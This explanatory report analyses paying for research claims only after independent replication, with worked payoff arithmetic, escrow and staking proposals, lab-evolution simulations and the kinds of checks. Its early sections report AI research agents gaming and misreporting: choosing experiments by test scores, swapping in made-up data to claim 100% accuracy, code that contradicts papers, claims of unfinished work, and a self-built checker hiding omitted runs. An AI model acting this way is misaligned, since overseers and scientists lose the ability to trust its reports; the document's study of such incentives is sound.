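# Independent replication as a delayed reward for research claims

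## Paying for a research claim only after someone else reproduces it

A replication-gated reward is credit, money or a training signal that a researcher receives for a claim only after an independent check of that claim has succeeded. The researcher may be a person, a team or an AI system. A training signal is the score a learning algorithm uses to decide which behaviour to strengthen, so its role for an AI system is roughly that of pay for a person. The claimant reports the result and would collect the reward, and the replicator checks the result. Proposals like this appeared in the 2010s, after teams in psychology, cancer biology and other fields had tried to repeat published findings and often failed. They have returned now that AI systems write whole research papers.

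Research is usually rewarded before anyone else has tried the experiment. Human researchers get most of their credit at publication, because publications count towards jobs, grants and tenure. *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes publication as the currency of academic science, and notes that journals prefer positive, novel and clean results to negative ones and replications. An AI research agent, a system that designs, runs and reports experiments with little human help, gets its credit when a grader scores the output.

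### What early credit pays for

Even honest research can produce false findings. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds against a disease, and 100 of them work. The base rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, is 10%. If the tests have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the laboratory finds 80 of the 100 working compounds. At the customary threshold for statistical significance, 5% of the 900 useless compounds also test positive, which adds 45 false positives. The laboratory now has 125 positive findings to publish, and 45 of them (36%) are wrong. This share is the false discovery rate. It equals α(1 − b) / (α(1 − b) + πb), where b is the base rate, π is power and α is the false positive rate.

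Lower power raises the false discovery rate. At 20% power, the same laboratory finds only 20 working compounds alongside its 45 false positives, a false discovery rate of 69%. Early credit encourages low power. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a model by Munafò and Higginson in which researchers who maximise their career success spend most of their effort on novel results and run small studies with a power of 10–40%.

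If a replicator runs a fresh experiment on each of the original 125 findings, with 80% power and the same threshold, about 64 of the 80 real effects and about 2 of the 45 false ones will replicate. The false discovery rate falls from 36% among the original findings to roughly 3% among those that replicate. *An Economic Approach to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science* argues more generally that a surprising first finding should barely change opinion, while a few good independent replications make it much more reliable, yet researchers seldom have a reason to run them. Requiring replication also denies payment to 16 claimants who were right, and the arithmetic assumes that the replicator's errors are independent of the claimant's.

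The calculation so far assumes that everyone is honest and that false claims come from bad luck. Rewarding claims before they are replicated also encourages reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure that sets the reward without doing what the measure is meant to track. For example, an agent rewarded for accuracy on a test set can train a hundred versions of a model and report the one that scored highest by chance. The temptation grows with the reward, as Gall, Ioannidis and Maniadis (2017) point out about human authors in *The credibility crisis in research*.

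There is experimental evidence that AI systems select results this way. Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train on the first, compare versions on the second (the validation set), and keep the third (the test set) for a single final measurement. Choosing between experiments by their test scores makes that measurement unreliable, because the winner will be partly lucky. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that write papers from start to finish. Each system has an internal reward function that picks which experiment goes forward. For each of 20 projects, the researchers took five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and had the reward function choose one. They then inverted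 the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result and vice versa, and repeated the selection.

Across 200 trials in each condition, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the bottom-ranked experiment to choosing it 49% of the time, while Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported flattering metrics, so this fault is narrower than cheating in general. But they did find undisclosed data substitutions. In one experiment, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, which should cap accuracy at about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs, after replacing the supplied data with a subsample or with data it had made up.

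Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor judge papers, half of which contained a known flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Anyone who rewards a claim after reading only the finished paper has the same limited evidence as the auditor had in the first case.

The systems in that study ran on models that are now well out of date. Newer agents are better, but most of what they hand in still has serious defects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Minnesota and several US national laboratories, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists proposed the directions from their own work and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agents had those conditions in front of them,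 with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met them all, and 114 failed on integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a second analysis of the same papers, gives examples of what the integrity items cover: every number in the paper should come from the saved output of a run, and the code should do what the paper describes. In 90 of the papers the code did something else. In 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. (Many papers had more than one defect.)

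The figure of 114 comes from strict grading, in which a paper fails if it fails a single item. But when Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold to 90% of the items, only the three strongest agents gained, and the other six still had no paper that passed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 clean papers out of 15, but it was also the judge, so its lead calls for a little caution. A paper can misdescribe its own method and still be right, so an integrity defect does not show that its conclusion is false. The benchmark offered no reward for publication, so the counts do not directly measure reward hacking. They do give a rough idea of how often a finished-looking paper from a current agent would earn credit for work that it misreports.

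Asking the claimant to check more carefully seems to be a weak remedy. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the runs by hand and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of its launch script. It then built a completion checker from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

### The DeepMind escrow

The fullest current design for withholding credit comes from Google DeepMind, where Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, sketch a market in which AI agents and human scientists trade data, ideas and laboratory time. Replication in human science is mostly unpaid work that takes time away from paid work, and they would like the market to pay for it. Their tool is an escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a reward until a stated condition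 is met. It would run as follows:

1. The claimant publishes a finding and begins to earn licensing royalties or other intellectual-property income from it.
2. A smart contract, which is a program that moves money automatically when a coded condition holds, locks part of that income.
3. The market issues a bounty to an independent laboratory with no stake in the outcome. Specialised AI auditors may design the protocol for repeating the finding or trying to break it.
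4. If the laboratory succeeds in repeating the experiment, the contract releases the locked money to the claimant.
5. If it fails, the market updates its record of which findings rest on which, and automatically notifies everyone whose work builds on the failed one.

Step 5 is easy to overlook but may matter as much as the payment. Human scientists go on citing refuted papers for years, partly because nobody tells them about the refutation. Tomašev and colleagues would ideally also withdraw findings that depend on a refuted one, directly or through other findings.

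The scheme is an untested proposal, and much of it is unspecified. The claimant keeps any income the contract does not lock, but Tomašev and colleagues do not say how much it should lock, so the incentive could be strong or negligible. They also do not say where the locked money goes if a replication fails. The scheme works only for claims that earn money, so it would not cover a theorem or negative result that brings in no royalties.

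The proposal does address another difficulty, the oracle problem. A smart contract cannot observe an experiment. It acts on a report that the experiment worked, and a person or agent can get that report wrong or forge it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using instruments that cryptographically sign their raw measurements. This would show which machine produced the numbers and when, but not whether the right compound was in the machine, so they add that laboratories may also need to confirm where their samples came from.

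### Two forerunners from 2016

The escrow idea is about a decade old. Knuteson (2016), in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*, described a sale between two anonymous scientists who deal through a broker. The buyer has a question, say which molecule enables a certain reaction, and the seller has an answer. The seller puts up a stake, something the claimant loses if the claim turns out wrong. In Knuteson's example the buyer hands over 100 dollars for the answer plus a 100-dollar deposit, the seller stakes 50 dollars, and the broker keeps 50 dollars as a fixed fee. The buyer gets the answer straight away and has until an agreed date to show the broker whether it was right. In dollars, each party ends up with:

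| By the agreed date | Seller | Buyer | Broker | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer proves the answer right | +50 | −100 | +50 | 0 |
| Buyer proves the answer wrong | −50 | −100 | +50 | +100 |
| Buyer proves nothing | 0 | −200 | +50 | +150 |

Because of the payments in the charity column, the buyer pays the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and so has no reason within the deal to call a good answer bad. The deposit gives the buyer a reason to report back. Knuteson concludes that sellers will come forward only when they are pretty sure of their answer. This is slightly overstated, because at these amounts sellers can expect to profit whenever their odds of being right are better than even. With a larger stake or a smaller prize, they would need better odds.

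Later that year, in *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis* (2016), Knuteson offered the exchange as a complete answer to irreproducible research. A drug company about to spend a million dollars on a project could first spend ten thousand on a few questions about the finding behind it. But the answers belong to whoever buys them, and Knuteson expects scientists to sell their most reliable results and publish the shakier ones. This would help the companies but make the public literature worse.

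In *Science Translational Medicine* in April 2016, Michael Rosenblatt, then chief medical officer of the drug company Merck, proposed that drug companies make their deals with universities depend on whether the results could be reproduced, and receive compensation when they could not, according to Academe Blog's *Big Pharma, "Money-Back Guarantees," and Academic Freedom* (2016). Press coverage presented this as Merck demanding refunds, and many scientists were outraged. In *Would paying by results improve reproducibility?*, deevybee (2016) found the article itself milder. It gave Rosenblatt's personal opinion that the idea was worth a pilot, and companies would also give universities extra money up front to replicate their own findings before offering them. Eric Topol of the Scripps Translational Science Institute still thought there were better solutions, as Medical Xpress' *Money back guarantees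 for non-reproducible results?* (2016) reported. Unlike in an escrow, the university has the money from the start and may have spent it by the time a replication fails.

### What any scheme has to settle

These designs differ on most practical details, including what counts as a check. A replicator can rerun the original analysis on the original data, test the claim on new data, or test it under new conditions. This choice determines which faults the check can detect. Rerunning the code would expose many of the mismatches that Lee and colleagues counted, but not the selection that Luo and colleagues found, because the same code on the same test set returns the same lucky score.

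Someone then has to declare the result. Knuteson leaves this to the buyer, with the broker judging the evidence, while under DeepMind's contract the outcome would depend on the independent laboratory's report. Knuteson also describes a simpler version for when all three parties can agree on a test procedure in advance. The broker follows the procedure, the buyer needs no deposit, and the buyer gets a full refund if the answer is wrong. Such a criterion, fixed before the replication begins, is a verdict rule.

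Schemes differ on who pays for the replication. Under the Reproducibility Initiative, a 2012 service described in Error Statistics' *good scientist badge of approval* (2012), authors paid to have their own work replicated, at an estimated 10% of the original research cost. Rosenblatt proposed that industry contribute, and DeepMind's bounty comes from the market. Stakes and long escrows favour claimants with money to spare, a problem that Tomašev and colleagues concede in a related proposal for negative results. Gall and colleagues worry that audits and replications take time from other research, and that past some point the reform does more harm than good.

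The wait for a replication depends heavily on the field. Rosenblatt says a biomedical replication takes two to six scientists one to two years. A field trial of a drought-resistant crop takes at least one growing season, however quickly an AI system designed the crop. Knuteson's protocol sets a deadline for this reason, but the DeepMind procedure does not.

The most common case may well be a claim that nobody checks. If the escrow pays out at a deadline anyway, careless claimants are safest publishing work that is too dull or too expensive for anyone to repeat. If the money stays locked, claimants with good results go unpaid because nobody chose to replicate their work. Knuteson returns the seller's stake without any payment and fines the buyer for not reporting a result. That works when a buyer asked the question and will eventually find out the answer, but most published papers have no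 such buyer.

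## How withheld credit changes the payoff from careless work

Withholding credit until a claim replicates makes careless work less profitable, but does not by itself make careful work the better choice. The balance depends on these quantities:

- R is the reward and S is the stake.
- p is the chance that the claim is true.
- π is the replicator's power and α is the replicator's false positive rate.
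- c is the chance that anyone checks the claim.
- D is today's value of a dollar that arrives after the wait. For a two-year wait it is about 0.83, if the claimant discounts the future at 10% a year.
- U is what the claimant receives if nobody checks.

A true claim passes a check with probability π and a false one with probability α, so the overall chance of passing is

q = pπ + (1 − p)α

and the claimant's expected payoff from one claim is

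V = D × [c(qR − (1 − q)S) + (1 − c)U].

(A claimant who hands over the stake in cash at the start also loses the use of it during the wait, which costs a further (1 − D)S.)

Once a claimant has a finding and knows that someone will check it, submitting it is worthwhile if q is greater than S/(R + S). With no stake, that threshold is zero, so even a shaky finding is worth submitting. The delay shrinks the payoff from careful and careless work in the same proportion, so it favours neither, but it can discourage people from doing the research at all.

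### Careful and careless labs

Income also depends on how many claims a lab produces, and careless labs produce more. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) compare two kinds of lab. In both, 10% of the hypotheses tested are true and studies have 80% power. The careful lab has a false positive rate of 5% and runs 0.625 studies per period. The careless lab has a false positive rate of 20%, but cutting corners lets it run 0.765 studies per period. The table shows results for one lab of each kind over 1,000 periods, assuming that a replicator with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate checks every positive finding. These results were calculated for this report from Smaldino and McElreath's parameters and are not their own findings.

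| Over 1,000 periods | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 625 | 765 |
| True positive findings | 50 | 61 |
| False positive findings | 28 | 138 |
| Findings that replicate | 41 | 56 |
| Findings that fail to replicate | 37 | 143 |

If every positive finding earns a reward, the careless lab collects 199 rewards to the careful lab's 78, about 2.5 times as many. Rewarding only replicated findings reduces that ratio to about 1.35. Most of the remaining lead comes from the careless lab's speed, which lets it run 22% more studies, and the rest comes from about seven false findings that pass replication by luck.

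A stake can close this gap because the careless lab fails almost four times as often. If a lab loses about 14% of the reward for each failure, the two labs earn the same.

Apart from the delay, withholding a reward until a claim replicates is equivalent to paying it at once and taking it back if replication fails. The refunds that Rosenblatt proposed therefore give much the same incentive as an escrow. Under either scheme, the claimant can lose at most the reward itself. In this example, a failure has to cost the claimant 1.14 times the reward before careful work is as profitable as careless work, so the claimant would also have to put up a stake of at least 0.14 times the reward.

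If replicators check only some claims, the stake needed to deter careless work depends on what unchecked claims earn. If they earn the full reward at a deadline, the total loss from a failed check has to be 1.14/c times the reward, where c is the fraction of claims checked. The stake then has to be about ten times the reward when 10% of claims are checked, and over a hundred times when 1% are. If unchecked claims earn nothing, a 14% stake is still enough, but every lab earns far less. At a 10% chance of a check, the reward would have to be about 19 times larger to give the careful lab what it used to earn from publication, even before any stake. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) models a similar constraint for journals. A researcher will run an experiment only if they expect enough attention from publication, and a journal cannot offer more than certain publication.

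### The 2016 simulation

The better-known part of Smaldino and McElreath's paper simulates a whole field in which successful labs train the next generation. None of the 100 labs cheats or responds to incentives. Each has an effort level between 1 and 100, and more effort lowers its false positive rate but slows its work. All the labs start at 75, the level of the careful lab above.

In each time step, labs run studies and publish every positive result. A new finding earns 1 point, and publishing a replication of another lab's finding earns half a point. The original lab gains 0.1 points if the replication confirms its finding and loses 100 if it fails. One of the older labs then closes. The lab with the most points out of ten picked at random founds a new lab, which copies its founder's methods with occasional small changes. Each run lasts a million steps, and the results are averages over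 50 runs.

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort fell steadily and false findings multiplied when labs did no replication. Requiring labs to devote 25% or 50% of their studies to replication slowed the decline, but effort eventually fell to its minimum even at the 50% rate.

Smaldino and McElreath also ran a version in which how often labs replicate studies could evolve, but its code had a bug. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues found the bug after Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description, as they report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). In the corrected version, replication first rises to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, because replications are always publishable and labs can do them sloppily. Once effort has fallen far enough, sloppy new research has a higher payoff and replication declines again. The other results held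 up, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge the bug but keep their conclusion in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023).

Smaldino and McElreath investigated why a penalty of 100 times the reward did not work, using a simpler model in which half the labs were careful and half were careless. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average, but some careless labs escaped detection, and the luckiest of these had the highest scores. Since the highest scorer in each group of ten founds the next lab, carelessness spreads even when careless labs score lower on average.

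Few findings were checked in the main simulation, even when labs spent half their studies on replication. Labs pick findings to replicate at random from the published literature, which can grow to a million results. A hundred labs can make at most about 5,000 replication attempts in 100 steps, the expected lifespan of a lab. Once the literature is full, a finding therefore has at most about a 0.5% chance of being checked while its lab still exists. By the arithmetic above, that chance would have to be about 1.1% for a penalty of 100 just to equalise the average payoffs of careful and careless labs. The collapse may therefore be due as much to the scarcity of checks as to the escape of a few lucky labs.

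### Checking every claim before paying

When reward depends on replication, a lab earns nothing from a claim that nobody has checked. Careless labs still benefit from working faster, and this advantage can be large if a lab loses nothing when a replication fails. In Smaldino and McElreath's equations, effort reduces false positives but does not increase power, so without a penalty for failure, extra effort takes time and gains the lab nothing. A lab with the minimum effort of 1, which declares two-thirds of false hypotheses true, would earn about 2.3 times as much as the careful lab, even if every claim were checked.

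Once the stake exceeds α/(1 − α) of the reward, which is 5.3% here, a false claim loses money on average. With the 14% stake, a lab free to choose its effort would settle at about 32, with a false positive rate of 11%. The stake has to reach about 23% before the original effort of 75 is the most profitable choice. These figures are calculated from average payoffs, and the stake has to be somewhat larger if jobs and grants go only to the very top labs, because careless labs' incomes vary more. But the effort collapse in the 2016 simulation does not occur under a scheme that checks every claim and charges a moderate stake.

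The effect of withholding credit depends on the quality of the replicator. In the simulation the labs check each other, so the checks get worse as effort falls. If the replicator in the worked example had the careless lab's false positive rate of 20%, the careless lab's lead with no stake would grow from 1.35 to about 1.7.

Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, reaches a similar conclusion about speed using a different model. The scientist in this model chooses how confident to be before publishing, with the aim of earning as much credit per unit of time as possible. If perfect screening ensures that only accurate results earn credit, the scientist maximises pλ(p), where p is the chance that the result holds up and λ(p) is the number of studies completed per unit of time at that standard. For Heesen's illustrative curve, λ(p) =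 1 − p², the best choice is to publish at 58% confidence. Perfect screening is in effect the same as giving credit only after an infallible replicator confirms the result, and the scientist still hurries. Adding a stake as large as the reward, lost if the result fails, would raise the target to 77%.

Hurrying may not be bad. In the worked example, the careless lab produces more true, replicated findings than the careful one, 49 to 40 per 1,000 periods, but it needs about four replications per finding, compared with about two for the careful lab. If replications are cheap and nobody acts on a claim before it is checked, the faster lab may be better for society. If they are expensive, the careless lab's extra replications cost the replicator money, and a stake makes the lab pay part of that cost. A flat fee of 12% of the reward for each submission would also equalise the two labs' payoffs,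 but claimants would pay it on successful claims too.

### Better hypotheses and whole-lab audits

So far the base rate has stayed fixed at 10%, but labs can raise it by thinking harder about what to test. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) adds this to the 2016 model by letting labs spend effort on theory, which moves them from hypotheses that are true 1% of the time towards ones that are true 25% of the time. High effort survived without replication if the field's methods could keep false positives low. With less precise methods, effort collapsed without replication and recovered when 10% of studies were replications, though replication without theory still failed.

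Making the reward depend on replication should strengthen this effect. If the careless lab in the table raised its base rate from 10% to 25%, its replicated findings per study would more than double, but its positive findings would rise by only 35% because it already reports so many false ones. The same incentive may push claimants towards safe or easily checked topics.

Replicators could also judge a lab on its whole record. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) added random audits of established labs to the 2016 simulation in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*. Each audit covered at least 50 papers, so luck mattered less. Audits covering 1.94% of all papers prevented the collapse in 95% of runs, while only 0.2% of runs without audits avoided it.

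That result depends heavily on the assumption that audited labs, and the labs closest to them, respond by trying harder. When Barnett and colleagues removed that response, audits of 1.35% of papers prevented the collapse in only 0.4% of runs, down from 71%. The audits worked better without the closure of the worst labs, but they did not work at all when labs started at an effort of 50 or lower. Stewart and Plotkin likewise found that the low-effort state is stable in every field they modelled, so a reform that protects good habits may be unable to restore them.

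### Who keeps the replicator honest?

All these calculations assume that the final verdict is honest. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, asks when people who have no interest in the truth will still investigate and report accurately. One example is a doping test with two blood samples. The agency testing the second sample has no reason to do the test properly, because no evidence remains that could contradict it. Its report is therefore useless as a check on the first agency, which has no reason to be honest either. Strulovici proves that when investigators work one after another and the number of samples has a fixed limit, even 1,000, no system of rewards and punishments can prevent the same failure.

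When an experiment can always be repeated, Strulovici proves that suitable incentives can sustain honest work, and that society can learn the answer to any degree of confidence short of certainty if the rewards and punishments are large enough. In the proof, each investigator can pay to run an experiment that points to the right answer more often than not, and then makes a public report. The process continues until public confidence in one answer crosses a threshold. Investigators whose reports match that answer are rewarded, and the others are punished. The result also holds when the evidence could run out, as long as the chance that more remains never gets too small.

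This supports paying for claims that later evidence vindicates. But a scheme that stops after a single replication has a weakness, because the replicator is like the second blood-testing agency. Someone has to be able to check the replicator too, or the claimant must have some other reason to expect an honest verdict. Even a small chance that a later investigator is honest can be enough if the rewards and punishments are proportionately larger. The theorem shows only that honest reporting is possible under the right incentives, and everyone might still settle into reporting nothing useful.

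### Keeping the stake moderate

A penalty as harsh as the one in the simulation would make even careful work unprofitable if replicators checked every claim. In the worked example, 37 of the careful lab's 78 positive findings fail to replicate, although 10 of those 37 are true. With a stake of 100 times the reward, the lab would lose about 46 rewards on each finding it submitted. The careful lab breaks even at a stake of about 1.1 times the reward and the careless lab at about 0.4, so a fairly wide range of stakes would make careful work profitable and careless work unprofitable.

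Low-powered replications narrow this range. If the replicator's power is 50% instead of 80%, the careful lab's break-even stake falls to about half the reward, and nearly half of its findings that fail to replicate are true. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, point out that whatever makes first findings unreliable in a field tends to make its replications unreliable too. A large stake may therefore do the most damage to honest claimants in the fields with the most false claims. Smaldino and McElreath advise against being very harsh on researchers whose results fail to replicate, and add that some work, such as large clinical studies, is difficult or impossible to repeat.

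Stakes also discourage surprising claims. At a stake of 23% of the reward, a claimant should keep quiet about any finding with less than about a 19% chance of being true, although a few such findings would be very important. Strulovici's incentives avoid this by varying with the claim. An investigator who contradicts a nearly settled opinion receives a large reward if later evidence supports the claim, and only a mild punishment if it does not. A replication-gated reward could do something similar by setting R and S according to how likely the claim seemed beforehand, though someone would have to estimate that likelihood.

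## What reproduction, replication and generalization each catch

The right stake depends on how likely true and false claims are to pass the check, and those chances depend on what the replicator does. There are three kinds of check:

- A reproduction runs the same analysis on the same data, with the original code or with code rebuilt from the description.
- A replication tests the same claim with new data or, in machine learning, with new training runs.
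- A generalization test asks whether the claim holds under conditions that the original study did not cover, such as another population or another benchmark.

These definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), with one addition. The National Academies count a study as a replication only if it obtains its own data. Here, a fresh training run of a machine learning model also counts, even on an old dataset, because training involves chance and a new run therefore gives new evidence.

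### Two words with swapped meanings

Researchers have used "reproduction" and "replication" in opposite senses. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who wanted colleagues to be able to regenerate every figure in a finished work with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. In 2009, a machine learning workshop paper swapped the two words, and others copied it. Some political scientists used "replication" for both.

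The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers, then switched them back in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A "Results Replicated" badge therefore means another team got the result using the authors' own code and data if the badge dates from before 15 May 2020, or using code and data the team built itself if the badge is later. A contract that pays "on replication" without defining the word could pay for either kind of check.

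### One claim, six faults

Suppose a claimant reports that method A beats method B by 2 points at training an image classifier. On a public test set, A's classifier labels 84% of the images correctly and B's labels 82%.

A replicator could rerun the claimant's code with the same data and random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The replicator could also rebuild the code from the paper and run it on the same data. A replication would train both methods several times with new seeds and score them on new images from the same source. A generalization test would use other benchmarks. The table shows whether each check would expose each fault, assuming the replicator uses the claimant's code for the replication and the generalization test.

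| Fault | Rerun of the original code | Rebuilt code, same data | New runs, new test images | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers | If it includes training | If it includes training | Yes | Yes |
| Coding error | No | Usually | No | No |
| Test data leaked into training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best seed reported | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning to one benchmark | No | No | Partly | Yes |
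| Wrong interpretation | No | No | No | No |

A replicator who trains the models can easily expose invented numbers, because real training will almost never produce the same ones. But invented numbers will go undetected if the replicator only recomputes the averages from a file of scores supplied by the claimant.

Something like this may have happened with an influential 2002 psychology study, which found that people proofread better with evenly spaced deadlines. A recent replication failed. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), in *[138] Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined data files that one of the replicators had received in 2006. The files reproduced all nine means and standard errors in the paper's main figure, though not all of its test statistics. Uri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that someone tampered with the data. One of the study's two authors had argued that the files might not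 be the actual data. Both authors have since asked the journal to retract the article, which had not finished that process by the end of August 2026.

A replication tests only whether the claim is true, so it won't catch someone who invents a 2-point gap and happens to be right.

Suppose the coding error is a misplaced decimal point that sets method B's learning rate to a tenth of the intended value, so B learns too slowly. Rerunning the code repeats the error and gives the same wrong answer, as the National Academies warn can happen when an error goes undetected. New seeds, images and benchmarks do not help either if B still runs through the same faulty script. A replicator who writes fresh code from the paper's description would probably not make the same mistake, and the gap would vanish.

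Leaked test data needs a different remedy. Suppose copies of some test images are also in the training set, and method A is better at memorising. Rerunning the code returns the same false number, and rebuilding it does not help because the copies are in the data. The replicator has to find test images that were not in the training set. (If the leak is in the code, for instance in a script that mixes test images into the training set, then new images would leak through the same script and rebuilding is the better check.)

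The best-seed fault can produce a gap of about 2 points even when A and B are equally good. Suppose that luck changes the score of a single run with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that scores follow a normal distribution. If the claimant trains A with 20 seeds, the best run will on average score about 1.9 points above A's true level. A typical run of B scores close to that level, so luck accounts for nearly the whole reported gap. A rerun with the winning seed will reproduce the gap, but with new seeds the expected gap is zero. Rebuilt code usually exposes the fault too, because it seldom makes the same random choices even from the same seed.

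The replicator needs more than one new seed, though. With a single new run of each method, luck alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more in A's favour about 8% of the time. Averaging five new runs of each would reduce that to less than once in a thousand attempts.

Tuning to one benchmark is harder to call a fault. Say the claimant spent months adjusting A's settings to this benchmark and left B on its defaults. Some of the gain may come from fitting the particular test images, and that part would disappear on new images of the same kind. The rest may come from fitting the kind of picture the benchmark contains, such as single objects on plain backgrounds, and that part would disappear only on a different benchmark. A would then beat B on this benchmark but not in general. So a failed generalization test doesn't show whether the original result was false or just narrower than the claimant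 thought.

None of the checks in the table catches the last fault, a wrong explanation for a real result. Suppose A does score 2 points higher than B on every benchmark, but only because it trains for twice as long, while the claimant credits a new formula. To discover this, somebody has to suspect the training time and train B for just as long. A scheme that rewards the score difference will reward this claim in full, even though its explanation is wrong.

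A check can generally expose faults only in the parts of the work that the replicator redoes from scratch, so a check that takes more work is not always stricter. A replication that runs the claimant's code on new images misses the misplaced decimal point, which a reproduction with rebuilt code would probably have found with less work.

Reproduction doesn't catch results that are due to ordinary statistical luck, just as it doesn't catch a result picked from the best seed. In the earlier example of the 1,000 compounds, every false positive would pass a reproduction, because repeating the same analysis on the same measurements gives the same result.

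### How often papers pass the weakest check

A reproduction only asks for a number that the claimant already has, so nearly every paper ought to pass. Many do not. The Institute for Replication had 67 teams try to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal, as Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (2026). The result depended heavily on where the teams started:

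| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

The final dataset is what remains after researchers have cleaned the data, excluded participants and constructed their variables. Someone who starts from this dataset can't see mistakes made in those steps. The machine learning equivalent is to start from a file of saved scores instead of training the models.

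Much of the drop is due to missing files. The raw data and the scripts for cleaning them were each fully available in only 46.3% of cases. Raw data were complete in 31 cases, but only 19 cases were fully reproduced overall, so at least 12 of the 31 fell short for some reason other than missing raw data.

The teams also found coding errors or reporting inconsistencies in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but around a quarter of all the articles had at least one problem that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Some teams also noticed that the shared files appeared to have changed after publication. An escrow would have to guard against this, so the third party should store its own copy of them on the day the claimant submits the claim. Brodeur and colleagues recommend permanent archives for the same reason.

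Older papers across the social sciences were even harder to check, mostly because the data were missing. The US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE, a programme that sampled papers from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers in SCORE's reproducibility study. Analysts tested 143 papers. They reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effects and within 0.05 of the original p-values.

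Success again depended on what analysts had to start with. With the original data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely, but only 11% did when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, point out that the rate of approximate reproduction drops to 17.5% if papers without data count as unverified. A replication-gated reward would in effect count them that way, since a claimant who shares nothing cannot pass.

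Miske and colleagues caution that a failed reproduction does not show that a finding is wrong. The person attempting it may have made a mistake, used slightly different data, or worked from an incomplete description. A claimant whose files do not run should probably be allowed to fix them and try again. Allowing retries would be a bad idea for a replication, because repeated attempts make a lucky success more likely.

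Researchers' claims are reproducible much more often when they know they must share their data and code. *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that over 85% of claims were reproducible in 110 recent articles from economics and political science journals with this requirement.

SCORE also ran robustness checks, which fall between reproduction and replication because they keep the original data but try other reasonable analyses. For method A, a robustness check might average the accuracy over categories of image instead of over all images, which would expose a claimant who had picked the more flattering measure. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, though 74%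 reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% pointed the opposite way.

About half of the papers that SCORE tried to replicate passed. The Center for Open Science says that the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another. This is to be expected, because each check exposes different faults, as the table shows.

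### Releasing the reward in parts

A graduated scheme would release part of the reward after each level of check. ACM's badges already work a little like this, with separate marks for reproduced and replicated results. The National Academies list four questions that could serve as steps:

1. Can others check the data and analysis?
2. Do the data and analysis support the result?
3. Does the result appear again in the same setting?
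4. Does it appear in a broader range of settings?

For illustration, a scheme might release 5% of the reward after a reproduction from raw data, 70% after a replication and 25% after a generalization test. Most of the reward should probably depend on replication, because it is the first of the three checks to catch findings that came from luck in the data. The generalization payment works better as a bonus for broad claims than as a penalty for narrow ones, since a result that holds in only one setting may still be true and useful.

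The scheme has some advantages over a single payment. The claimant gets some payment without waiting for a new experiment, and has a reason to organise the files. The replicator can check whether the numbers match the code before anyone pays for new data.

The main objection is that claimants would stop at reproduction, the easiest level, and they would have good reason to. Suppose all the positive findings from the careful and careless labs compared earlier pass a reproduction. When the whole reward depends on replication, the careless lab earns 1.35 times as much as the careful one. If 5% of the reward comes after reproduction instead, the ratio rises to about 1.46. At 25% it is about 1.8, and at 50% about 2.1, most of the way back to the 2.5 it reaches when every positive finding earns a reward. The ratio rises because the first instalment rewards the number of positive findings, and the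 careless lab has far more of them.

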